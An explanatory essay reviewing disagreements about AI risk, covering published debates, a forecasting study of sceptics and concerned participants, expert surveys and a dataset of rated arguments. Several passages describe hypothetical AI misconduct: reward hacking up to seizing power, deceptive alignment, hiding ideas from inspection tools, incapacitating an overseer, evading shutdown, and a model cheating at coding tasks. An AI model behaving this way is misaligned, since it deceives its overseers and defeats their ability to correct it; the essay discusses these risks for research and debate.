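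Demski partly agreed, but thought that this misdescribed MIRI's work. One of its main results, logical induction, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't had time to prove. Ngo had classed it with research on perfect rationality, while Demski saw it as a step towards reasoners with limited computing power. He said that researchers in agent foundations started from idealized rationality and tried to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this would achieve much if the ideal was incoherent. By then they disagreed about where research should start, a much narrower question than whether rationality is real.

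Issa Rice tried to sort out the different versions in *Something like realism about rationality*. The title includes "something like" because people also disagree about what the disagreement is. Rice rebuilt Shah's argument from three premises, added a fourth, and guessed who might reject some of them.

| Premise | Who might reject it |
|---|---|
| It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it | Soares and Yudkowsky |
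| Real AGI systems are at least two levels above theories of rationality | Rice names nobody |
| Theories of rationality will always be imprecise | Demski |
| Even a precise theory is hard to apply to AI systems that people built without using it | Rice names nobody |

The first three premises must all be true together, while the fourth would be enough by itself. Rice concluded that Ngo doubted whether a good theory could exist, and that Shah doubted whether having one would help align an AGI. If this is right, a successful new theory might change Ngo's mind but not Shah's. But the division is too simple, because Shah had also said he expected such theories to remain imprecise. Rice's table of likely objectors is also guesswork, although it gives each of them a specific claim to accept or deny.

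The dispute came up again when Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to agent foundations research. Altair compared the research to the theory of computation, where someone who has the idea of a computing machine can work out much of the theory without more data. An anonymous commenter replied that people and current AI models are both available for experiments, and asked why a theory of agency that doesn't apply to either should apply to the first AGI. The commenter also suspected that few intuitive ideas have a formal theory as neat as computation's.

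Another reader defended theory with examples such as Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments about relativity. The commenter answered that the successful theories had survived because scientists later tested them. Seven years after Ngo's proposal, people were still arguing about which earlier concept agency resembles. A list of famous successes can't settle that question, since each side can choose scientific examples that suit it.

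### Whether dangerous failures can be studied in advance

In December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed their disagreements on Slack. Conjecture published a lightly edited transcript with a summary. Readers can check Conjecture's summary against what both people wrote, and see how much of the conversation the two spent finding out what the other meant.

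Christiano and Alfour differed early on about how much money would go to alignment. Christiano predicted 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano guessed that this was partly because they defined alignment work differently, and that Alfour would say much of the spending wasn't real alignment work. Alfour confirmed that this was what he had been trying to say.

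They then discussed whether researchers can safely study dangerous failures in the laboratory before AI systems are able to cause a catastrophe. Christiano distinguished reward hacking from deceptive alignment. In reward hacking, a system gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in how people evaluate it, and in the extreme case it might seize power to do so. He thought researchers could almost certainly study this in advance and measure whether their remedies worked. Deceptive alignment is roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. If this turned out to be a real problem, Christiano thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in the same way.

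Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over. He expected AI systems to change in ways that made earlier methods useless. For example, a model with internet access might start storing information there, and researchers who inspected only its parameters would miss it. Researchers might also train a model against their own inspection tools, and so teach it to represent forbidden ideas in ways the tools couldn't detect.

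Christiano replied that they could study the second problem as soon as they had the tools. He kept asking why such a change should come at about the same time as the ability to cause a catastrophe. Alfour said the two didn't have to coincide, but the change wouldn't come early enough to leave time to study it. This turned a general doubt about experiments into a question about how much warning people would get, which neither man estimated. If the change appears in harmless models three years before dangerous ones exist, Christiano's approach may work well, but three weeks' warning would be almost useless.

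### A crux that both accepted

Christiano proposed training one AI to suggest plans and using a second to help people evaluate them. Alfour objected with a scenario in which the supervisor can judge a plan's effects only up to a day ahead, so the planner learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. When the planner later becomes able to plan years ahead, it suggests a plan with a terrible long-term result, and the supervisor approves it.

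Christiano thought the story left out the most important part, how the planner improved without the supervisor improving too. In his version, both were outputs of the same network and learned from the same data, so whatever taught the planner to look years ahead should also help the supervisor. Alfour understood this only after several rounds of questions. Until then, the misunderstanding had looked like a disagreement about whether supervision could work.

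Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner might use tools, write notes or build a successor until much of the important thinking took place outside the network its developers had aligned. Christiano called this passing the buck, because if an AI is hard to align because it will build another system that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why the second system is hard to align. He compared the situation to people wondering, before the invention of writing, whether it would change what humans valued. They would have had a long time to deal with the problem. Alfour said that AI systems would change much faster, and Christiano replied that they would also get faster at solving the problem.

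Near the end, Christiano wrote that he took the crux to be Alfour's concern that even if developers aligned AI models in a narrow sense, the models would become part of a larger and smarter system that wasn't aligned, and that very few of Christiano's technical tools would help with that. Alfour marked this as correct. Christiano also granted that, in principle, a model with something as simple as pencil and paper could end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally.

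This was a success, since neither had named the point in the list of topics he sent beforehand. But they had about 20 minutes left, which Alfour thought was too little to explore it, so they changed the subject. Neither had said how far his overall view would move if he turned out to be wrong.

They spent the remaining time discussing what evidence would make AI companies slow down. Christiano described an experiment with a deliberately weak overseer, in which an AI behaves well while the overseer can correct it, then incapacitates the overseer as soon as it can, with no failed attempts beforehand. He thought that this result, combined with tests showing that a real takeover had a chance of success, would convince the leading companies. In the median case he expected significant delays, though he thought political and institutional obstacles would make it difficult to delay for more than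 a year or two. Alfour expected people to dismiss a laboratory result because the system already in use was behaving well.

Christiano saw problems with the experiment too. Language models learn from text written by people, so they may learn how much oversight people can provide. A model might then behave well with an artificially weak overseer and fail only once it was more capable than humans. Anthropic's later experiment on a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks supports part of his view, since the researchers produced a worrying failure in the laboratory and found a change that reduced it. The experiment couldn't test Alfour's claim, which was about changes in later systems.

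### A summary that both sides approved

In late 2021, MIRI published long conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and others, which ended without convergence. A year later, Soares had a more limited exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had sent him drafts of a series of posts on AI risk, and Soares replied that they left out one of the key difficulties. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarizes the resulting discussion. The two revised the summary until both were reasonably happy with how it described the difficulty and their disagreement.

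Soares and Karnofsky disagreed about training an AI to do the work of an alignment researcher. Soares thought there were deep reasons why training an AI to make important scientific progress would be dangerous. He expected that, by default, it would start pursuing aims such as gaining resources and avoiding correction, without properly absorbing the safety properties its developers wanted. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods. They agreed on what the danger would be, but not on how strongly the ability to do original research leads to it.

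Soares later published *Truth and Advantage*, the notes that had started the discussion. He recalled that Karnofsky had considered the issues "kinda orthogonal" to his own point, and they hardly appeared in Karnofsky's final draft. The two therefore had to discover that they were talking about different subjects before they could disagree about the difficulty.

A comment on Karnofsky's post suggested that a background model might underlie the disagreement. The commenter believed that Soares saw the bottleneck in intellectual progress as noticing where your models are wrong and then letting go of them. The commenter thought the bottleneck was finding useful, correct pieces of a model among an enormous number of possibilities. This difference could affect the risk, because an AI that does research mainly by monitoring its own thinking and changing course has to direct itself to a large extent,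 while one that mainly searches for useful pieces might leave more of the direction to people. Karnofsky and Soares could agree on every sentence of their summary and still have different views of how research is done from day to day.

### Tacit assumptions in a public argument

William MacAskill, a philosopher, criticized Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* soon after it came out in September 2025. He thought it relied too much on the analogy with evolution, treated any misalignment as catastrophic, and implicitly assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the argument didn't need a jump. Each side complained that the other had recast its claims.

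MacAskill's last criticism claimed to identify a hidden premise, and MIRI rejected that diagnosis, much as Demski had rejected Ngo's. The two sides may have been talking about different things. The chance that AI systems could overpower humanity if they tried might be 1% one year, 10% the next and 50% the year after. There would be no sudden jump, but at some point developers would deploy a system whose failure they couldn't undo, and their methods would have to work on that system the first time.

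A critic may think the argument assumes a jump, because they see cause for worry only if the system is very different from earlier ones. A defender may instead distrust experience with earlier systems because people can't learn what a system would do with a chance of taking over by observing one that has no such chance. Rather than argue about jumps, they could ask how much people can learn from systems that are too weak to be dangerous. Christiano and Alfour had reached much the same question three years earlier.

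### Starting from agreement

Later in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", to list what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is strong AGI, which would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems. On policy, they supported more transparency from AI companies and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

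The two sides still disagreed about what will happen. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change. Since both sides accepted the same two conditionals, the obvious candidate for a double crux is whether strong AGI will come soon.

The word "deployed" makes this less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, so they can accept the conditional about strong AGI and still think its condition is very unlikely to be met. In the *AI 2027* scenario, most of the early effect comes from an AI company using its systems for its own research, which requires hardly anyone else to adopt them. Both views are consistent with the sentence all five authors signed. If strong AGI were developed next year, they might still disagree about how soon it would stop being a normal technology.

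People can agree on transparency without settling any of this. Those who expect an intelligence explosion want outsiders to be able to see it coming, and those who don't expect one want evidence about how companies are really using AI. The essay therefore gives policymakers something to act on, even though it records no change in any author's forecasts.

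## Forecasting studies and surveys of people who disagree

Recording people's probabilities before and after a discussion shows how far each person moved. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 2022 tournament where experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly taken in the case for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

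The Institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together under agreed rules. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the Institute expected all of them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. It began its search for these "concerned" participants with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

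The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. A moderator usually joined the calls. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky before the study began, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

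### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
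| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news without taking part, so it can't show how much of the five-point fall came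 from the discussions.

The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecast was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the medians is smaller, at 32 rather than about 250, but the difference in percentage points is larger.

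### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the study, participants wrote down the best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that concerned participants thought that alignment is technically difficult, progress is fast, and competition makes developers less careful. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

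One concerned participant argued that survival would require many things to go right. Nothing in the published list of sceptics' summaries corresponds to this, which may matter, although the sceptics did argue that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The two arguments reflect the same difference in framing that separates Soares from people who expect humanity to muddle through. The sceptics also put much more emphasis than the concerned group on the precautionary argument that people should prepare for extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. They may have been describing the reason that would persuade them.

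The researchers did not directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, and some participants said their opponents had misunderstood their arguments or had the facts wrong. Someone can also summarize an argument well without knowing which parts its supporters rely on most.

### Measuring the value of an answer

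Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know which discoveries before 2030 would change people's forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100. For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely it was to come true and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers combined these answers with each participant's overall forecast to calculate the participant's implied probability of a catastrophe if the crux did not come true.

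Value of information is how far someone expects an answer to change their belief. The study measures it on a logarithmic scale because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Let U be the catastrophe and C the candidate crux. A person who gives U a probability p has an uncertainty of H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero if they are certain and highest at 50%. The value of information is the amount of uncertainty they expect to lose by learning whether C is true:

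VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U if not C))].

With base-10 logarithms, this formula reproduces the values in the study's worked examples. Dividing the result by H(P(U)) compares the question with one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

One example is a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the participant's forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The expected size of the shift is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. The two terms are equal because a consistent person's expected upward and downward shifts must cancel out. Learning the actual outcome would move this participant by 37.5 points on average, so the crux produces a fifth of that shift. On the logarithmic scale, it scores only about 5% of what learning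 the outcome would.

In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1% and also gives a crux a 20% chance. They would move up to 3.37% or down to 0.41%, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. This is an eighth of the other participant's shift, but it scores higher on the logarithmic scale, at about 9.5%, because the sceptic started with much less uncertainty.

These examples show how informative the best question was for a typical member of each group. No question resolving by 2030 was as informative for a group as a whole, evidently because people in the same camp had different cruxes. The highest median score for any such question was 2.43% among concerned participants and 1.15% among sceptics.

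### What would change each group's mind

The participants and researchers suggested about 250 ideas, which the researchers narrowed to 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. The results for six of the questions show how differently the groups reacted. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's would be.

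| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
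| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

In the last row, the groups were 70 points apart on whether the US would require testing, but this wasn't a crux because the answer would not have changed either group's median forecast. They were much closer on some advances in capability, and the sceptics sometimes thought them more likely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant. So the sceptics' low forecasts don't simply reflect low expectations of AI's capabilities.

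The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests they have learned something surprising. The alternative is that people defer to their peers. Either way, these questions don't reveal the underlying crux, because a participant who says "I would worry less if Paul Christiano worried less" has not said what Christiano would need to discover.

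The groups' other leading questions also differed. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, dangerous AI abilities and war between major powers. The sceptics cared about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody, and whether AI systems would seek power in the real world. Research that settled one group's questions might therefore do little to persuade the other.

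### The best shared crux

To find shared cruxes, the study used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is how much less two people are expected to disagree once they know the answer to a question. The calculation uses a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities, to measure how much each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The result is positive if the answer is expected to bring their views closer together and negative if it is expected to push them further apart.

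Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The strongest shared crux was the question in the table's first row, about an evaluation by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project. Its ten-minute or one-hour version was the best question for 49 of the pairs. But the question was expected to reduce the median pair's disagreement by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

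The forecasts of two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael, show where the expected agreement comes from. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the crux a 15% chance of resolving yes and would hardly change the risk estimate either way. Yael gave it a 31.5% chance and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% after a yes or lower it to 19.4% after a no. The gap between them would grow to about 30.3 points after a yes and shrink to about 19.2 after a no.

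The expected gap is 20.9 points under Blake's probabilities for the two answers and still 22.7 under Yael's. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, and has no reason to expect Blake to become noticeably more worried. In percentage points, then, all the expected convergence comes from Blake's belief that Yael overestimates the chance of a yes.

The same reasoning explains why some questions were expected to push people apart. The strongest example was whether respected alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6%, close to the sceptics' forecast. But sceptics gave this only a 3% chance, and the outcome they expected would make the concerned group more worried.

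The shared crux could be answered yes at any time, but a no can't be final until the end of 2030. For a yes, METR or a project with similar aims must conclude that the most advanced models, operating "in the wild", can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade being deactivated. An agent that broke out of a test environment and attacked another organization's computers would be evidence about some of these abilities, but an evaluator would still have to conclude that the most advanced models have all three.

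The two camps might also draw different lessons from a yes answer. Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the study, suggested that people imagine different events when they make conditional forecasts. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system that defies a powerful government's attempts to switch it off, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the criteria. A real incident would show which picture was closer, so people might react very differently from how they predicted in 2023.

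Once the 2030 questions have answers, researchers will also be able to compare the groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust the more accurate group about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but that result gives little reason for a sceptic to change their mind if they think extinction is unlikely because killing everyone is hard.

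### Whether better questions would help

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to find stronger cruxes and invited readers to suggest some. Its results give some reason to think the wording of its questions was at fault. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But the median participant in each group saw no value in learning whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another thought everything depended on who judged them.

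Answers could also change with the version of the question. Participants considered whether AI systems would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if this happened. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, which was lower than the same group's forecast if the killings didn't happen. People with more time may have thought about how governments would respond. With only 11 people in a group, the difference could also be chance.

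Participants never forecast what they would believe if several events happened together. As the case of Ann and Ben showed, two beliefs can account for a whole disagreement even if changing either one alone does little. Small effects can also add up. Ten independent questions that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40% of the original disagreement. The study's questions were certainly not independent, so this example only shows that weak effects from individual questions don't rule out a strong combined effect.

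The Institute also suggests that a single strong crux is unlikely when people disagree a lot, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This doesn't follow from the mathematics. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves give an example in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would almost completely resolve their disagreement. The participants could have disagreed in this way, so the finding that they didn't is informative.

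Better questions would probably help less with the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%. The median sceptic would put the risk at only 1.3% even after AI systems had killed large numbers of people twice. Sceptics who would react so little must be relying mainly on beliefs about what would happen after 2030.

### The pace of change and trust in theory

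The two groups' expectations were more alike over longer periods. Both expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 90% and the concerned 88%. They also gave similar chances, 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned, of severe effects from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being, within a thousand years. This question covered more kinds of harm as well as a longer period, so the agreement can't be attributed to the longer period alone.

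The median concerned participant estimated that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic estimated 2450. The sceptics thus expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most mental work and AI being in control. Some of them thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The two groups disagree about how capability turns into power, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar disagreement with *AI 2027*.

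Part of the 405-year difference may come from the wording of the question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether humans would still count as the main force if they followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if they gradually merged with machines. Two participants with the same picture of the future could have given very different dates by reading the question differently.

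Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to views that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities in real systems.

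Participants' reactions to a theoretical solution to alignment fit this account. If experts chosen by the concerned group judged that such a solution had been found, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. But a sceptic might ignore the experts' verdict because the solution was only theoretical, because of who gave the verdict, or because alignment had never been the sceptic's main reason for doubt.

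Caution about long arguments can't by itself produce a forecast as low as 0.12%. A sceptic who gave even a one-in-twenty chance that the concerned group's 20% was right would have to forecast at least 1%. The median sceptic must therefore either have given these arguments almost no weight or have had strong independent reasons to expect survival. The difference would matter a great deal for policy, since several sceptics regarded a 1% risk as high.

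Neither group has a record showing that its approach works for forecasts about 2100. Most evidence about superforecasters comes from questions that resolve within two years. One study found that experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation on some questions, but much less accurate than their short-term forecasts.

The study also can't separate trust in theory from how it chose participants. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, whose training favours past frequencies, and none of the concerned participants came from that group in the tournament. The Institute picked people whose positions were far apart, so the gap it studied was much wider than the one between typical tournament participants. Samples of 11 can also miss whole schools of thought. Even a random sample of that size, which this wasn't, would have a 31% chance of missing a view held by one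 in ten sceptics.

### A survey and a set of interviews

A larger survey points to a different explanation, that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

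Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew safety concepts better were generally more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

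The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field gave respondents one of four short passages to read, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and none clearly changed people's views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the Institute's study had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the arguments well, and they hardly changed their views either.

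The average answers from different professions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), suggest a more specific crux.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI systems will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
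| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The professions nearly agree that AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation, but they differ much more over whether people could still switch such a system off and whether present methods lead to AGI at all. Trying to convince an academic that AI systems will develop this drive might therefore mean arguing for something the academic already accepts. But safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people at most, and came mainly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their averages are a rough guide.

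The survey also shows how agreement with a general statement can hide a disagreement. 77% said technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. "Be concerned" could mean anything from keeping a possibility in mind to changing what you work on. Field built the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, so the survey could measure how common known objections were but was unlikely to uncover one that nobody had stated.

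Interviews give people more chance than surveys do to say that a question is wrong. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organization FAR AI, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Many experts rejected this definition and answered a question they preferred. A survey would have recorded their answers under the original definition, without showing that they had a different kind of system in mind.

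Seven of the 17 experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Adam Gleave, one of them, thought much depended on whether skill at short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, would extend to long ones, such as writing a textbook. Seven experts accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The rest may not have taken a side, since the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone.

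Some of these experts also thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments. People can therefore share the sceptics' distrust of theory and still consider AI an existential risk, as everyone in this sample did to some degree. Many of the experts criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample left out the people most likely to defend theoretical arguments. Seventeen interviews can show that people who worry about AI are divided, but not how many are on each side.

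### When the two sides can run a test

In other fields, adversarial collaborators can usually run an experiment on the question that divides them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2026) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. People rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned when their own prediction held and when their opponent's did. The sample included only scholars who had finished a project, so it leaves out any pairs who gave up because they couldn't agree on a test.

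*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The participants in the AI risk study could not run such a test because they could not observe the answer within eight weeks, though they could agree on what to look for and say how it would affect their views.

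## Tests of how well AI systems judge and write conceptual arguments

People can compare arguments about a question even when they can't observe the answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this ability for AI systems in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, and later named the test LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It covers conceptual questions, which experiments and proofs can't settle, such as those that Carlsmith identified in alignment research.

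The test assumes that experts who can't agree on a conclusion may still agree on how good an argument is in its context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions often depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down if the amount of good is infinite. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. But if she had limited her claim to finite cases, the objection about infinity would be nearly irrelevant. Alice and Bob can agree on all of this without agreeing about utilitarianism.

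### How experts rate a critique

LMCA, a dataset described in a 2025 paper, contains 560 texts that each take a position, 1,461 critiques that argue against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those critiques. The texts come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and other sources, and language models wrote some of them. The experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
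|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

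In the rubric's example of how to calculate centrality, a text claims that X and Y are independent, that each is 50% likely, and that either would be enough to establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X alone would reduce the probability of Z to 50%, a fall of a third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. A critique of both X and Y has a centrality of 1, since refuting both would leave Z with no support.

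Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Raters often agree on this product even if they disagree about its two parts. For example, one text claims that approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, lets them vote honestly without thinking strategically. A critique describes a voter who slightly prefers A to B and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she still has to think strategically. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the raters nearly agreed on how much of the position the critique refuted, though they disagreed about what it was attacking. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare models with experts only on the product.

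### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can derive a claim about what people ought to do from claims that only describe how things are. One text in LMCA offers a derivation:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and the text claims that both premises are purely descriptive. One critique wrongly objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Premise 1 only reports what somebody believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

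Another critique is that premise 2 is a moral claim, although it contains no moral words. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 overall and rated it completely correct. Its written reasoning described premise 1 as grammatically a description of a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside that belief as something the premise asserted. This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, so its usual performance was better. But Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures when their prompts included worked examples.

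The better critique identified an unstated premise, which is also necessary for finding a hidden crux. The model focused on the wrong sentence because it contained the word "ought". A reviewer checking an argument about AI safety could make the same mistake by attacking the sentence that sounds most contentious while accepting a bland one on which most of the argument depends.

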